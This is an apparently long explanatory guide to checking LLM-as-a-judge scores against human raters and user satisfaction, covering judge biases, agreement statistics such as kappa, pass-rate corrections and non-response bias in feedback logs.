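The same overlap can make a metric look very reliable. A standard measure of internal consistency is *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of criteria and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. For these five criteria it is 0.985 out of 1. A judge could get a value this high by basing all five ratings on a single overall judgment of each response.

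Internal consistency also depends on the answers being graded. For the science checklists, Zhu got 0.522 from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, which included errors, and 0.523 from the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the figure from 0.01 to 0.68. A more informative test would be to delete the delivery time from some polite replies and check whether their tone scores fall.

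Grading each criterion in a separate call is a fairly effective way to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli tried it with six cheaper judges, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. It costs more, since five criteria need five calls. Feuer and colleagues found that grading criteria separately changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of models, so a company that switches to this method should reset its pass thresholds.

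When criteria are graded separately, the scores still have to be combined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that a weighted sum treats every criterion as independent, although some matter only when others are met. For example, clear tracking instructions are little help if they are for the wrong parcel. A company could require a reply to pass on correctness before it earns points on any other criterion.

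### Longer answers

Early studies of judge models found a strong preference for longer answers, but the size and even the direction of this bias now depend on the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge, so length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in their choices.

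That is reassuring but doesn't show that padding has no effect. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are somewhat better on average, a fair judge should choose them more often, so a correlation of zero could hide a bias against length. Norman's team also used only one rubric, for comparing pairs, while Bedrock's judges grade one reply at a time and follow different instructions.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by adding filler to answers. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded versions by 0.24 to 0.44, a Claude judge leaned towards the shorter versions (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). The paper also compares some complete answers with versions that had useful material cut, and all the judges correctly preferred the longer version in 88–100% of cases. The first three judges therefore seemed to reward length whether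 or not it was useful, while Claude and GPT-4o distinguished filler from substance.

The bias toward long answers matters for satisfaction because users may dislike such answers, as users of the online marketplace Trendyol did. One correctness metric erred in the other direction by penalising extra facts.

A company could try to correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount per word. But longer replies often contain something the customer needs, as the shortened answers show, and the correction would remove credit for that too. The company could instead change the judge's instructions, though results have been uneven. *Judging the Judges* made 20 comparisons between a mitigation strategy and the usual prompt. The largest gains on MT-Bench were 11.5 percentage points for Claude and 7.5 for a judge it calls Flash, and only these two remained statistically significant after correction for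 multiple tests. Both are gains in overall performance, so they don't show how much the length bias fell. Choosing a judge that isn't swayed by filler is probably safer than adjusting a biased judge's scores.

### Formatting and style

To measure the effect of style, a researcher would change only features such as an answer's headings, bold type and confident tone, keep the information the same, and grade both versions. Chen and colleagues did something close to this with their harmless edits, but the results combine several kinds of surface change and don't isolate the effect of a bulleted list, for example. They also suggest that correcting for style can make judges less sensitive to important changes, since the setting that kept judges steady through nearly all the harmless edits also left them insensitive to most of the important ones.

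Style bias may arise partly because judges favor predictable text. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, with lower values meaning more predictable. Murugadoss and colleagues used perplexity alone as a quality score, with no rubric or prompt. On criteria concerned with the text itself, such as fluency, it correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for scores from prompted judges. This doesn't prove that judges grade by predictability, but a judge that did little else could still agree with people reasonably often, so such agreement would be weak evidence that it had followed the rubric.

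Rubrics can also favour certain styles. The style criterion in Feuer's study rewards varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly, conversational tone, and penalises unnecessary lists, but AWS's helpfulness prompt penalises formatting only when it makes information harder to find.

The shop can measure the effect on its own judge by turning each of 100 replies into a bulleted list, without changing the words, and grading both versions. If a single grade varies between runs by 0.49 points, as GPT-4.1's did in Microsoft's example, the average difference over 100 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.07, so a formatting bonus of 0.2 points would stand out clearly. Adding filler instead of bullets would test for length bias.

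### The judge's own model family

Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't establish this, because that answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of medical answers, instead compares the rank that a judge gives its own answer with the ranks that outside judges give the same answer. In one set of tests, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Presentation order and general generosity did not explain the difference.

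Using a rubric didn't reduce judges' self-preference, which was just as strong without one. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to grow. Hiding the names therefore offers almost no protection, perhaps because judges favour the text itself.

The bias can extend to a whole model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, estimates this from 7,489 individual verdicts with the model

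log-odds of "unacceptable" = strictness of the judge + tendency of the answering model + *β* × same family

The last term equals *β* when the judge and the answering model come from the same family and zero otherwise. The first two terms account for differences in judge strictness and model quality, so *β* isolates family bias. *β* was negative, so judges were less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. The paper describes the effect as modest, and correcting for it did not change the models' ranking.

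This correction assumes that every judge receives equally good answers from a given model, which is true if all judges grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this design and also doesn't let any judge grade its own output. It records the probability each judge assigns to the wording of each answer, to test whether familiarity explains why judges prefer answers from related models.

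Using judges from several model families limits the effect of any one family's errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared five open-weight judges and found 2.17 times as much disagreement across families as within them, after removing differences in how the judges used the scale. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed, so it does not save money.

If a shop keeps the same assistant and judge, a constant family bonus raises every month's score equally and doesn't distort the trend. But if the shop is considering an assistant from another developer, a judge related to the current assistant will bias the comparison against the new one. The shop can grade both assistants with two judges, one from each family, and average the results. Each assistant then gets the bonus from only one judge. If the two bonuses are about equal, they cancel out in the comparison,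 as does any difference in the judges' strictness.

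## Checking scores against human raters

The performance of judge models varies too much between models and rubrics for a company to rely on published results. To check its own judge, a company has to have people grade some of the same answers and compare their grades with the judge's. Mistakes in choosing the answers, instructing the raters or calculating agreement can make a poor judge look good.

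### Running a validation study

If 95% of the shop's replies are helpful, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five unhelpful ones, too few to show whether a pass-or-fail judge catches them. The shop should therefore add extra unhelpful replies to the sample. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies the claims that language models make about their users, also sampled by category. Claude Opus 4.7 had sorted about 144,000 claims into four categories, and a human rater checked 100 from each.

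The results from such a sample need weighting. Suppose the judge passes 90% of all the shop's replies, and the shop picks 100 that passed and 100 that failed. The raters pass 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. They agree with the judge on 160 of the 200 replies, or 80%, but across all the shop's replies the figure would be 88%, because the raters agree more often with the judge's passes, which are far more common than its failures. In the sample, the judge also catches 70 of the 80 bad replies, or 88%. After weighting, that estimate falls to 44%, because more than half of the shop's bad replies are among those the judge passed.

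Raters should grade without knowing the judge's verdict. In *The Personalization Mirage*, the rater saw neither the judge's label nor its reasoning, and didn't know which model had made the claim. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly-detection assistants, showed five experts GPT-5's score and explanation for each answer and asked only whether they agreed, which they did 93.8% of the time. People who read a plausible explanation before forming their own view tend to accept it, so this figure is not comparable with results from blind grading. The paper acknowledges this risk but says blind grading on five scales would have been too laborious for the experts. A company that finds this too laborious as well could ask for a blind grade on one scale.

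*Tiny Moves* (2026) gave its raters the same prompt as the judge. This fairly tests whether a judge applies the rubric as a person would, but it can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the raters both make because they lack information. The shop could also give a few raters the customer's order record and see how many verdicts change.

Using three human raters instead of one lets a company measure how often people agree with one another. Without that, it can't separate the model judge's mistakes from the rater's. Even Microsoft's experts gave the same score on a five-point scale only 60–70% of the time, and people disagree more about some aspects of tone.

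Low agreement between raters can result from a gap in the instructions. In a study of edited scientific claims, Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether each edit made a claim stronger than its evidence allowed. In one batch of 46 edits, one annotator judged in 32 cases that a more precise description made the claim too strong. The other two almost never did, and the instructions hadn't covered the question. The researchers had set a minimum agreement of 0.75 in advance, so they excluded the two kinds of edit that fell below it.

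If the judge disagrees with the raters, the shop can revise the prompt, but it must then test the final version on replies it didn't use for the revision. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt would each match the raters on 80% of replies in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, the best of them would match on about 87% of a sample of 100 by luck. Versions of one prompt usually make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but the best version's score would still be too high.

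Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.80 measured on 100 replies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.86.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both raters. It can be high by chance: if a judge and a rater each pass 95% of replies at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

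κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the two graded independently, each with their own pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. In this example, a judge and a rater have graded the same 200 replies:

| | Rater: pass | Rater: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 181 | 9 | 190 |
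| Judge: fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The judge and the rater agree on 182 of 200 replies, so p_o is 0.91. Both pass 95% of replies, so p_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05. The judge failed only one of the ten replies that the rater failed, and it also failed nine that the rater passed. A judge that passed everything would have had a higher percent agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.

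On a scale with several levels, ordinary kappa treats a near miss as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so if the rater gives a 5, the penalty is nine times as large when the judge gives a 2 as when it gives a 4.

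Spearman correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. It is the Pearson correlation between the answers' ranks. If a model judge scores every answer one point below a human rater, their Spearman correlation is 1, even though they never give the same score.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement in a similar way to weighted kappa:

α = 1 − (disagreement observed) / (disagreement expected by chance)

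It works with any number of raters and several types of scale, and it handles missing ratings, which helps when each rater grades only part of the sample.

Kappa and alpha both depend on how common each rating is. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones. If half the replies are good, its kappa is 0.80. If 95% are good, its kappa falls to 0.43, although the judge is just as accurate on each kind of reply. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but that label means little unless the reader also knows how common each rating was.

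Kappa becomes almost meaningless when ratings barely vary. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that ratings for the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly every summary had the same rating.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing a judge by a different measure, the average of its accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. This average doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad answers. It is 0.90 for the judge above in both cases, and 0.53 for the judge in the table, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The argument assumes that the correct verdicts are known, which is reasonable for delivery dates but less so for warmth.

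How a study treats ties can affect its agreement scores more than correcting for chance does. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of MT-Bench's human votes but had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.51. The gap between the two measures ranged from 34 to 41 points across their 21 judges, and they attribute it to chance agreement. But their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is about a third, as they estimate, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons, so ties probably account for most of the drop from 85%.

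### How closely judges match raters

Some of the closest agreement between model judges and human raters comes from a task with a clear right answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models, which compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained raters, who had reached 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot, did the same. For 36 of the judges, the correlation with the raters' average score was at least 0.80.

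The researchers then calculated kappa, because a judge can correlate well with people while being consistently harsh or lenient. Pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 reached the top tier by scoring close to the human range or above it. Han and colleagues call 23 of these "human-like" and four "super-consistent", but one judge with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent and another with 0.806 as human-like, because the range depends on only three pairs of people and shifts slightly with each judge. Many models, including some fairly small ones, can check an answer against a reference about as well as a trained person, but the same may not be true of a tone metric that has no reference answer.

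Results in medicine vary much more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared the results of those that reported common measures of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |

Correlations were lowest for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts graded on several qualities at once. GPT-4o, for example, reached only 0.48 on counselling replies. Correlations were generally higher for well-defined tasks, such as checking facts in a hospital summary. The medians come from different sets of studies, so the table doesn't show that kappa tends to be higher than correlation. The medians may also be too high, since researchers whose judge performs badly have less reason to publish.

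The standard used to measure a judge's agreement with experts can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one reviewed study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first figure is higher because, when experts disagree, almost any verdict will match one of them.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, a study of health chatbots in India, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement. They collected 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from people who regularly use chatbots. One woman asked whether she could expect a normal delivery after a caesarean. Three models answered the questions. Native speakers, about half of whom had helped write the questions, graded the answers on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no". GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model,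 graded the same answers.

Both judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for people's scores and 0.04 for the judges' scores, though the researchers also reported 0.07 for the judges in another analysis. The correlation between the judges' scores and people's scores was about 0.13 overall. For helpfulness, it was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

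Correlations are limited when scores barely vary, but the two judges still correlated with each other at about 0.40, so the narrow range doesn't fully explain their weaker correlation with human grades. Noise in the human grades probably explains some of the difference, and the judges may also share criteria for quality that people don't use. Agreement between two judge models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Newer judges might do better than GPT-4o, especially in these languages, but even the judges tested here ranked the three models' average scores in broadly the same order as people did.

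A judge's results on one task are also a poor predictor of its results on another. On MT-Bench, Norman's team measured a kappa of 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, a harder test where answers are objectively right or wrong, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and Claude's was 0.88.

### When a judge can replace a rater

No fixed level of agreement with people shows that a judge is good enough, because people agree with each other more on some tasks than on others. A simple test is to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, the judge agreed with individual raters on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while pairs of raters agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). With 90 items, that difference could easily be due to chance.

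*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 answers. The researcher leaves out one rater and checks for each answer whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. The judge beats the rater if it does significantly better after receiving a small bonus for being cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every rater, and a judge that beats at least half of them passes. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

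Because of the bonus, a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. The standard is also low when the raters are careless or the rubric is vague, because the judge then only has to match the group slightly better than a poor rater does. Passing is a good reason to stop paying for an extra rater, but it doesn't show that the raters were measuring the right thing.

### What agreement can miss

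A judge can agree with people by relying on a shortcut. RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, was designed to prevent judges from succeeding by always choosing the longer answer. Chen's team found that always choosing the shorter one was then correct for 59.7% of pairs. The shop can check its own sample by seeing how well the length of a reply predicts the raters' grades. If length predicts them nearly as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with the raters is weak evidence that it measures anything more than length.

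Even a judge that doesn't rely on a shortcut can match people on ordinary answers but miss a small change that matters. Chen's seven judges held steady through 94.5% of harmless edits but, on average, responded to only 31.9% of the important ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the most important edits, at 56.1%. Llama 4 Scout responded to only 9.3% but held steady through 97.9% of harmless edits, so a test of consistency alone would have ranked it near the top.

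All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain, though for one the difference was tiny. They caught 44.5% of the edits that extended a finding to a new domain, but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Changing "your parcel should arrive on Thursday" to "your parcel will arrive on Thursday" is the same kind of edit, and it would matter to a customer planning a birthday. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. A more sensitive setting would have caught more important changes but also raised more false alarms. Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

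The healthcare review reports a similar result for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts.

Zhu's main warning is that some statistics used to assess a judge without human labels may, like internal consistency, describe the set of answers more than the judge. Zhu also tested a dependability index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. When an answer needed six of the ten checklist items to pass, the judge made the right decision 90% of the time, but the index was 0.52. Even for verdicts with no errors, the index was only 0.54, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the judge is inaccurate.

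Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts, to see what a perfect judge would get. To learn about the judge itself, a company needs human labels or has to vary something about the judge, such as its prompt wording. Changing the wording shows only how stable the judge is, so measuring how often it is right still requires human labels.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

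A small set of human labels can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the human verdict as correct and describe the judge with two numbers. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good replies that the judge passes. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate will be

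*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the good replies that the judge recognises, and the second is the bad ones it lets through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values in Lee's main example, and passes 60% of replies. The true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. With this judge, the judged rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. Changes also look smaller than they are, so if the true rate rose from 50% to 60%, the judged rate would rise only from 60% to 66%.

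The correction is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of answers, which at these error rates implies that none are actually good. The interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. If half the answers were good, 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

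The shop could do better by ignoring this judge and using the raters' pass rate for the same 200 replies. A third option, prediction-powered inference, combines the two. The version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it:

θ = (human pass rate on the labelled replies) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

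If the judge passes 60% of all replies but 58% of the labelled ones, the labelled replies were probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate moves up a little. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human pass rate.

The table shows the 95% margins of error for 200 randomly chosen replies with human labels and 10,000 with only the judge's verdict, assuming a true pass rate of 50%. The margins come from the standard large-sample formulas.

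| Judge | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | ±6.9 points | ±9.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 | ±6.9 points | ±3.5 points | ±3.1 points |

The weaker judge adds little to the human labels even with the better method, but the stronger judge cuts the margin by more than half.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays valid when the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The shop could then label replies once and reuse the correction every month. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labelled replies that are typical of the replies being assessed.

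Fiedler shows that reusing the correction for a different assistant can give wrong results, because the judge's error rates can differ between assistants. Fiedler measures a judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for both assistants can reverse a comparison between them, and in one of Fiedler's tests the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A shop that replaces its assistant should therefore label some of the new one's replies before it trusts the old correction.

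Researchers already use the correction, with similar assumptions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. The paper used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, even though the labelled set contained no such pairs. It describes this step as plausible but untested.

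The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The same paper shows that an accurate overall rate doesn't make individual verdicts trustworthy. Its judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled and left the overall rate only 4 points off.

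### From raters to users

All of these methods compare the judge with raters, and the corrected pass rate estimates what raters would have said about every reply. Even correlations of 0.8 between judge and rater and 0.5 between rater and user leave the judge-user correlation, *r*, anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.92. Where it falls in that range depends on what the judge and the users respond to that the raters don't:

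*r* = *ab* + *c*√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

As before, *a* is the judge-rater correlation and *b* the rater-user correlation. The new term, *c*, is the correlation between the parts of the judge's scores and the users' verdicts that the rater's grades can't explain, and it can be anything from −1 to 1. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.40 + 0.52*c*, so the judge-user correlation can be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.92. If *a* is instead 0.69, the median correlation in the healthcare review, the range widens to between −0.28 and 0.97.

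The extremes are unlikely, but *c* need not be zero. It would be negative if the judge gave long replies higher scores, the raters didn't mind them and customers reading on their phones disliked them. It would be positive if the judge gave a reply a lower score for a confusing instruction that the raters overlooked because they never had to follow it. A modest *c* of −0.2 would give a correlation of 0.30 between judge and user, and 0.2 would give 0.50.

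As the judge agrees more closely with the raters, the range narrows toward the raters' correlation with users. A judge that copied the raters perfectly would have a correlation of 0.5 with users. The shop can't estimate *c* from a validation study of any size, because that requires customers' own verdicts on replies that the judge and the raters have also scored.

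## How user satisfaction is recorded

To measure how well its judge predicts satisfaction, the shop needs to know how satisfied its own customers are. It can ask them, or infer their satisfaction from what they do and write. Either way, it will learn about only some customers, whose views may differ from everyone else's.

### Thumbs buttons

When a customer presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, the log typically stores the vote, and sometimes a reason, with the conversation. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback. Nearly all 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some took both kinds on their website but only negative feedback on mobile, so a shift towards mobile use could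 lower the share of positive votes without any change in satisfaction. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for designers, shows the form for giving reasons only after a thumbs-down, so a company that follows it will learn little about why people liked an answer.

A thumbs-down may be a reaction to something other than the answer. When Frik's team tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, the users disagreed about whether the thumbs buttons referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Some of those asked to report a harmful response or a technical fault looked for a menu or customer support instead of using the buttons, so a thumbs log may miss some of the worst failures. Help Scout, which makes customer-service software, found that users often voted against answers because they disliked what they were told, for example about discounts. Those users were dissatisfied,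 but a better-written reply wouldn't have changed that.

Few users give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Google, Nam and colleagues found these votes on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Both figures describe the same votes, so response rates from different companies are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as turns or conversations.

### Non-response bias

A low response rate does little harm if the people who respond are typical, but dissatisfied users often have more reason to respond. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 1,000 replies in a month and 800 of them satisfy the customer. If 1% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones press a button, the log will contain 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, which is 29% positive when the true figure is 80%.

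It is easiest to see as a ratio:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (response rate of satisfied / response rate of dissatisfied)

In the example, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the ratio between the two response rates stayed constant, the log would at least show whether satisfaction was rising or falling. The table shows what can happen when the ratio changes, with 1,000 replies in each month.

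| Month | Satisfied | Satisfied who vote | Dissatisfied who vote | Up / down | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 800 | 1% | 10% | 8 / 20 | 29% |
| February: larger buttons | 800 | 2% | 20% | 16 / 40 | 29% |
| March: assistant asks happy customers to vote | 800 | 2% | 10% | 16 / 20 | 44% |
| April: better assistant, angrier complaints | 900 | 1% | 20% | 9 / 20 | 31% |

Larger buttons double the number of votes but do not change the percentage. In March the score rises by 16 points although nobody is more satisfied. In April the number of dissatisfied customers has halved, but the score is 13 points lower than in March.

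With only 28 votes, January's figure also has a margin of error of about 17 points. Ten times as many votes would reduce that to about 5 points, but the estimate would still centre on 29% instead of 80%.

The shop can't tell from its log how large the bias is. It would get the same 8 and 20 votes if 500 customers were satisfied and 1.6% of them voted, while 4% of the others did. It would also get them if only 286 were satisfied and 2.8% of each group voted.

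Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed assistant whose feedback was 34% positive when its estimated true quality was 83%. That estimate comes from an earlier publication of the same correction method, so it isn't an independent check. They also simulated biased votes on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw percentage of positive votes differed from the percentage based on GPT-4's scores by 25 to 43 points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic were still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond cut the error to between 4 and 13 points.

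Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can take these assumptions from its feedback channel. But the shop's log is consistent with at least three very different satisfaction rates, so the shop would need information from elsewhere. It could, for example, pick 200 customers at random and keep phoning until nearly all had answered.

*From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied users press feedback buttons more often than neutral ones. A company that checks its judge only on answers with votes is therefore testing it mostly on clear successes and failures, where the judge and users are probably more likely to agree.

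### Surveys after the conversation

A satisfaction survey usually asks about a whole conversation. For example, Intercom, a customer-service platform, records the conversation's ID, one of five ratings from "terrible" to "amazing", and an optional comment (*Submit a CSAT rating*, where CSAT means customer satisfaction). If the assistant sent six replies, a low rating doesn't identify which one dissatisfied the user.

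Surveys get more responses than thumbs buttons but still miss most conversations. According to Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, companies sent a survey after 39% of conversations and 21% of the customers who received one answered, so 8% of conversations were rated. Most of the unrated conversations were never surveyed. Fin is Intercom's AI assistant, and Intercom is promoting an alternative to surveys, so it has an interest in stressing their weaknesses.

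According to its help pages, customers tend to rate AI support more harshly than human support. If so, a company's ratings could fall when it moves conversations from its staff to an AI assistant, even if the answers are equally good.

The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana AI Chatbot Feedback Analysis* shows how unrepresentative a small survey can be. The state's chatbot received 94 responses in almost two years, about eight of them spam or tests. Opinions were polarised, with 41% positive, 46% negative and 13% neutral. Early responses came more often from state employees and officials elsewhere who were trying out the chatbot and were generally impressed. Later responses came more often from the public, and more of them were negative. This change in respondents could have lowered the ratings even if the chatbot stayed the same. Some people were also rating a chatbot that had never replied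 to them. A judge model has no answer to grade in those cases, so its average would leave them out.

A company that replaces thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a survey should start a new trend line. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* warns that a difference between two channels may come from how they collect ratings.

### Choices between two answers

In a side-by-side test, the customer sees two answers to her question and chooses one. The log records which one she preferred, not whether she liked either. bbvch-ai's *User feedback*, documentation for a chat platform, describes a mode in which a thumbs-up for one answer automatically gives the other a thumbs-down. Every comparison adds one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, so the votes are always 50% positive, whether customers liked both answers or neither. These votes are useful for ranking assistants, but the shop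 should keep them out of its satisfaction figures.

An A/B test gives each customer only one version of the assistant and compares the two groups. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before releasing a model. Since both groups use the same buttons in the same period, redesigned buttons or a busy season should affect both about equally. The comparison is still biased if one version makes people more willing to rate responses, as a chattier assistant might.

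### What users do

Langfuse, a platform for monitoring language-model applications, lists reading time, copying, accepting suggestions and retrying as signals that companies can log. They require no effort from users and are available for every interaction, but they are ambiguous. The shop's customer could have opposite reasons for the same action:

| Action | If she is satisfied | If she is dissatisfied |
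|---|---|---|
| Rephrases her question | The answer gave her a more specific idea | The assistant misunderstood her |
| Copies the answer | She wants to save the delivery date | She is pasting it into a complaint |
| Leaves | She has what she needs | She has given up |
| Returns next month | It helped last time | Another parcel is late |

What an action means also depends on the product. A long conversation may be a good sign for an assistant that people use for fun, but in Google's coding assistant, conversations with negative sentiment were the longest, averaging about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones.

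Nam's team compared developers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether developers returned. Developers may keep using a tool that annoys them if it saves time, or stop using one they like because their work has changed.

### Feedback inside the conversation

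Users also tell the assistant what they think, as in "Thanks, that's perfect" or "No, I asked about Friday". *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for such remarks in 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked users' messages for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained feedback, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human annotators on satisfaction (kappa 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50).

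An earlier project used GPT-4 to derive the signs of satisfaction from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The method may therefore be best at recognising how people who vote express themselves.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback far more often. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Their definition of negative feedback is broad and includes rephrasing a request or asking for missing information. Also, 75 of the conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had used to study feedback. Estimates of how common feedback is are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition and the sample.

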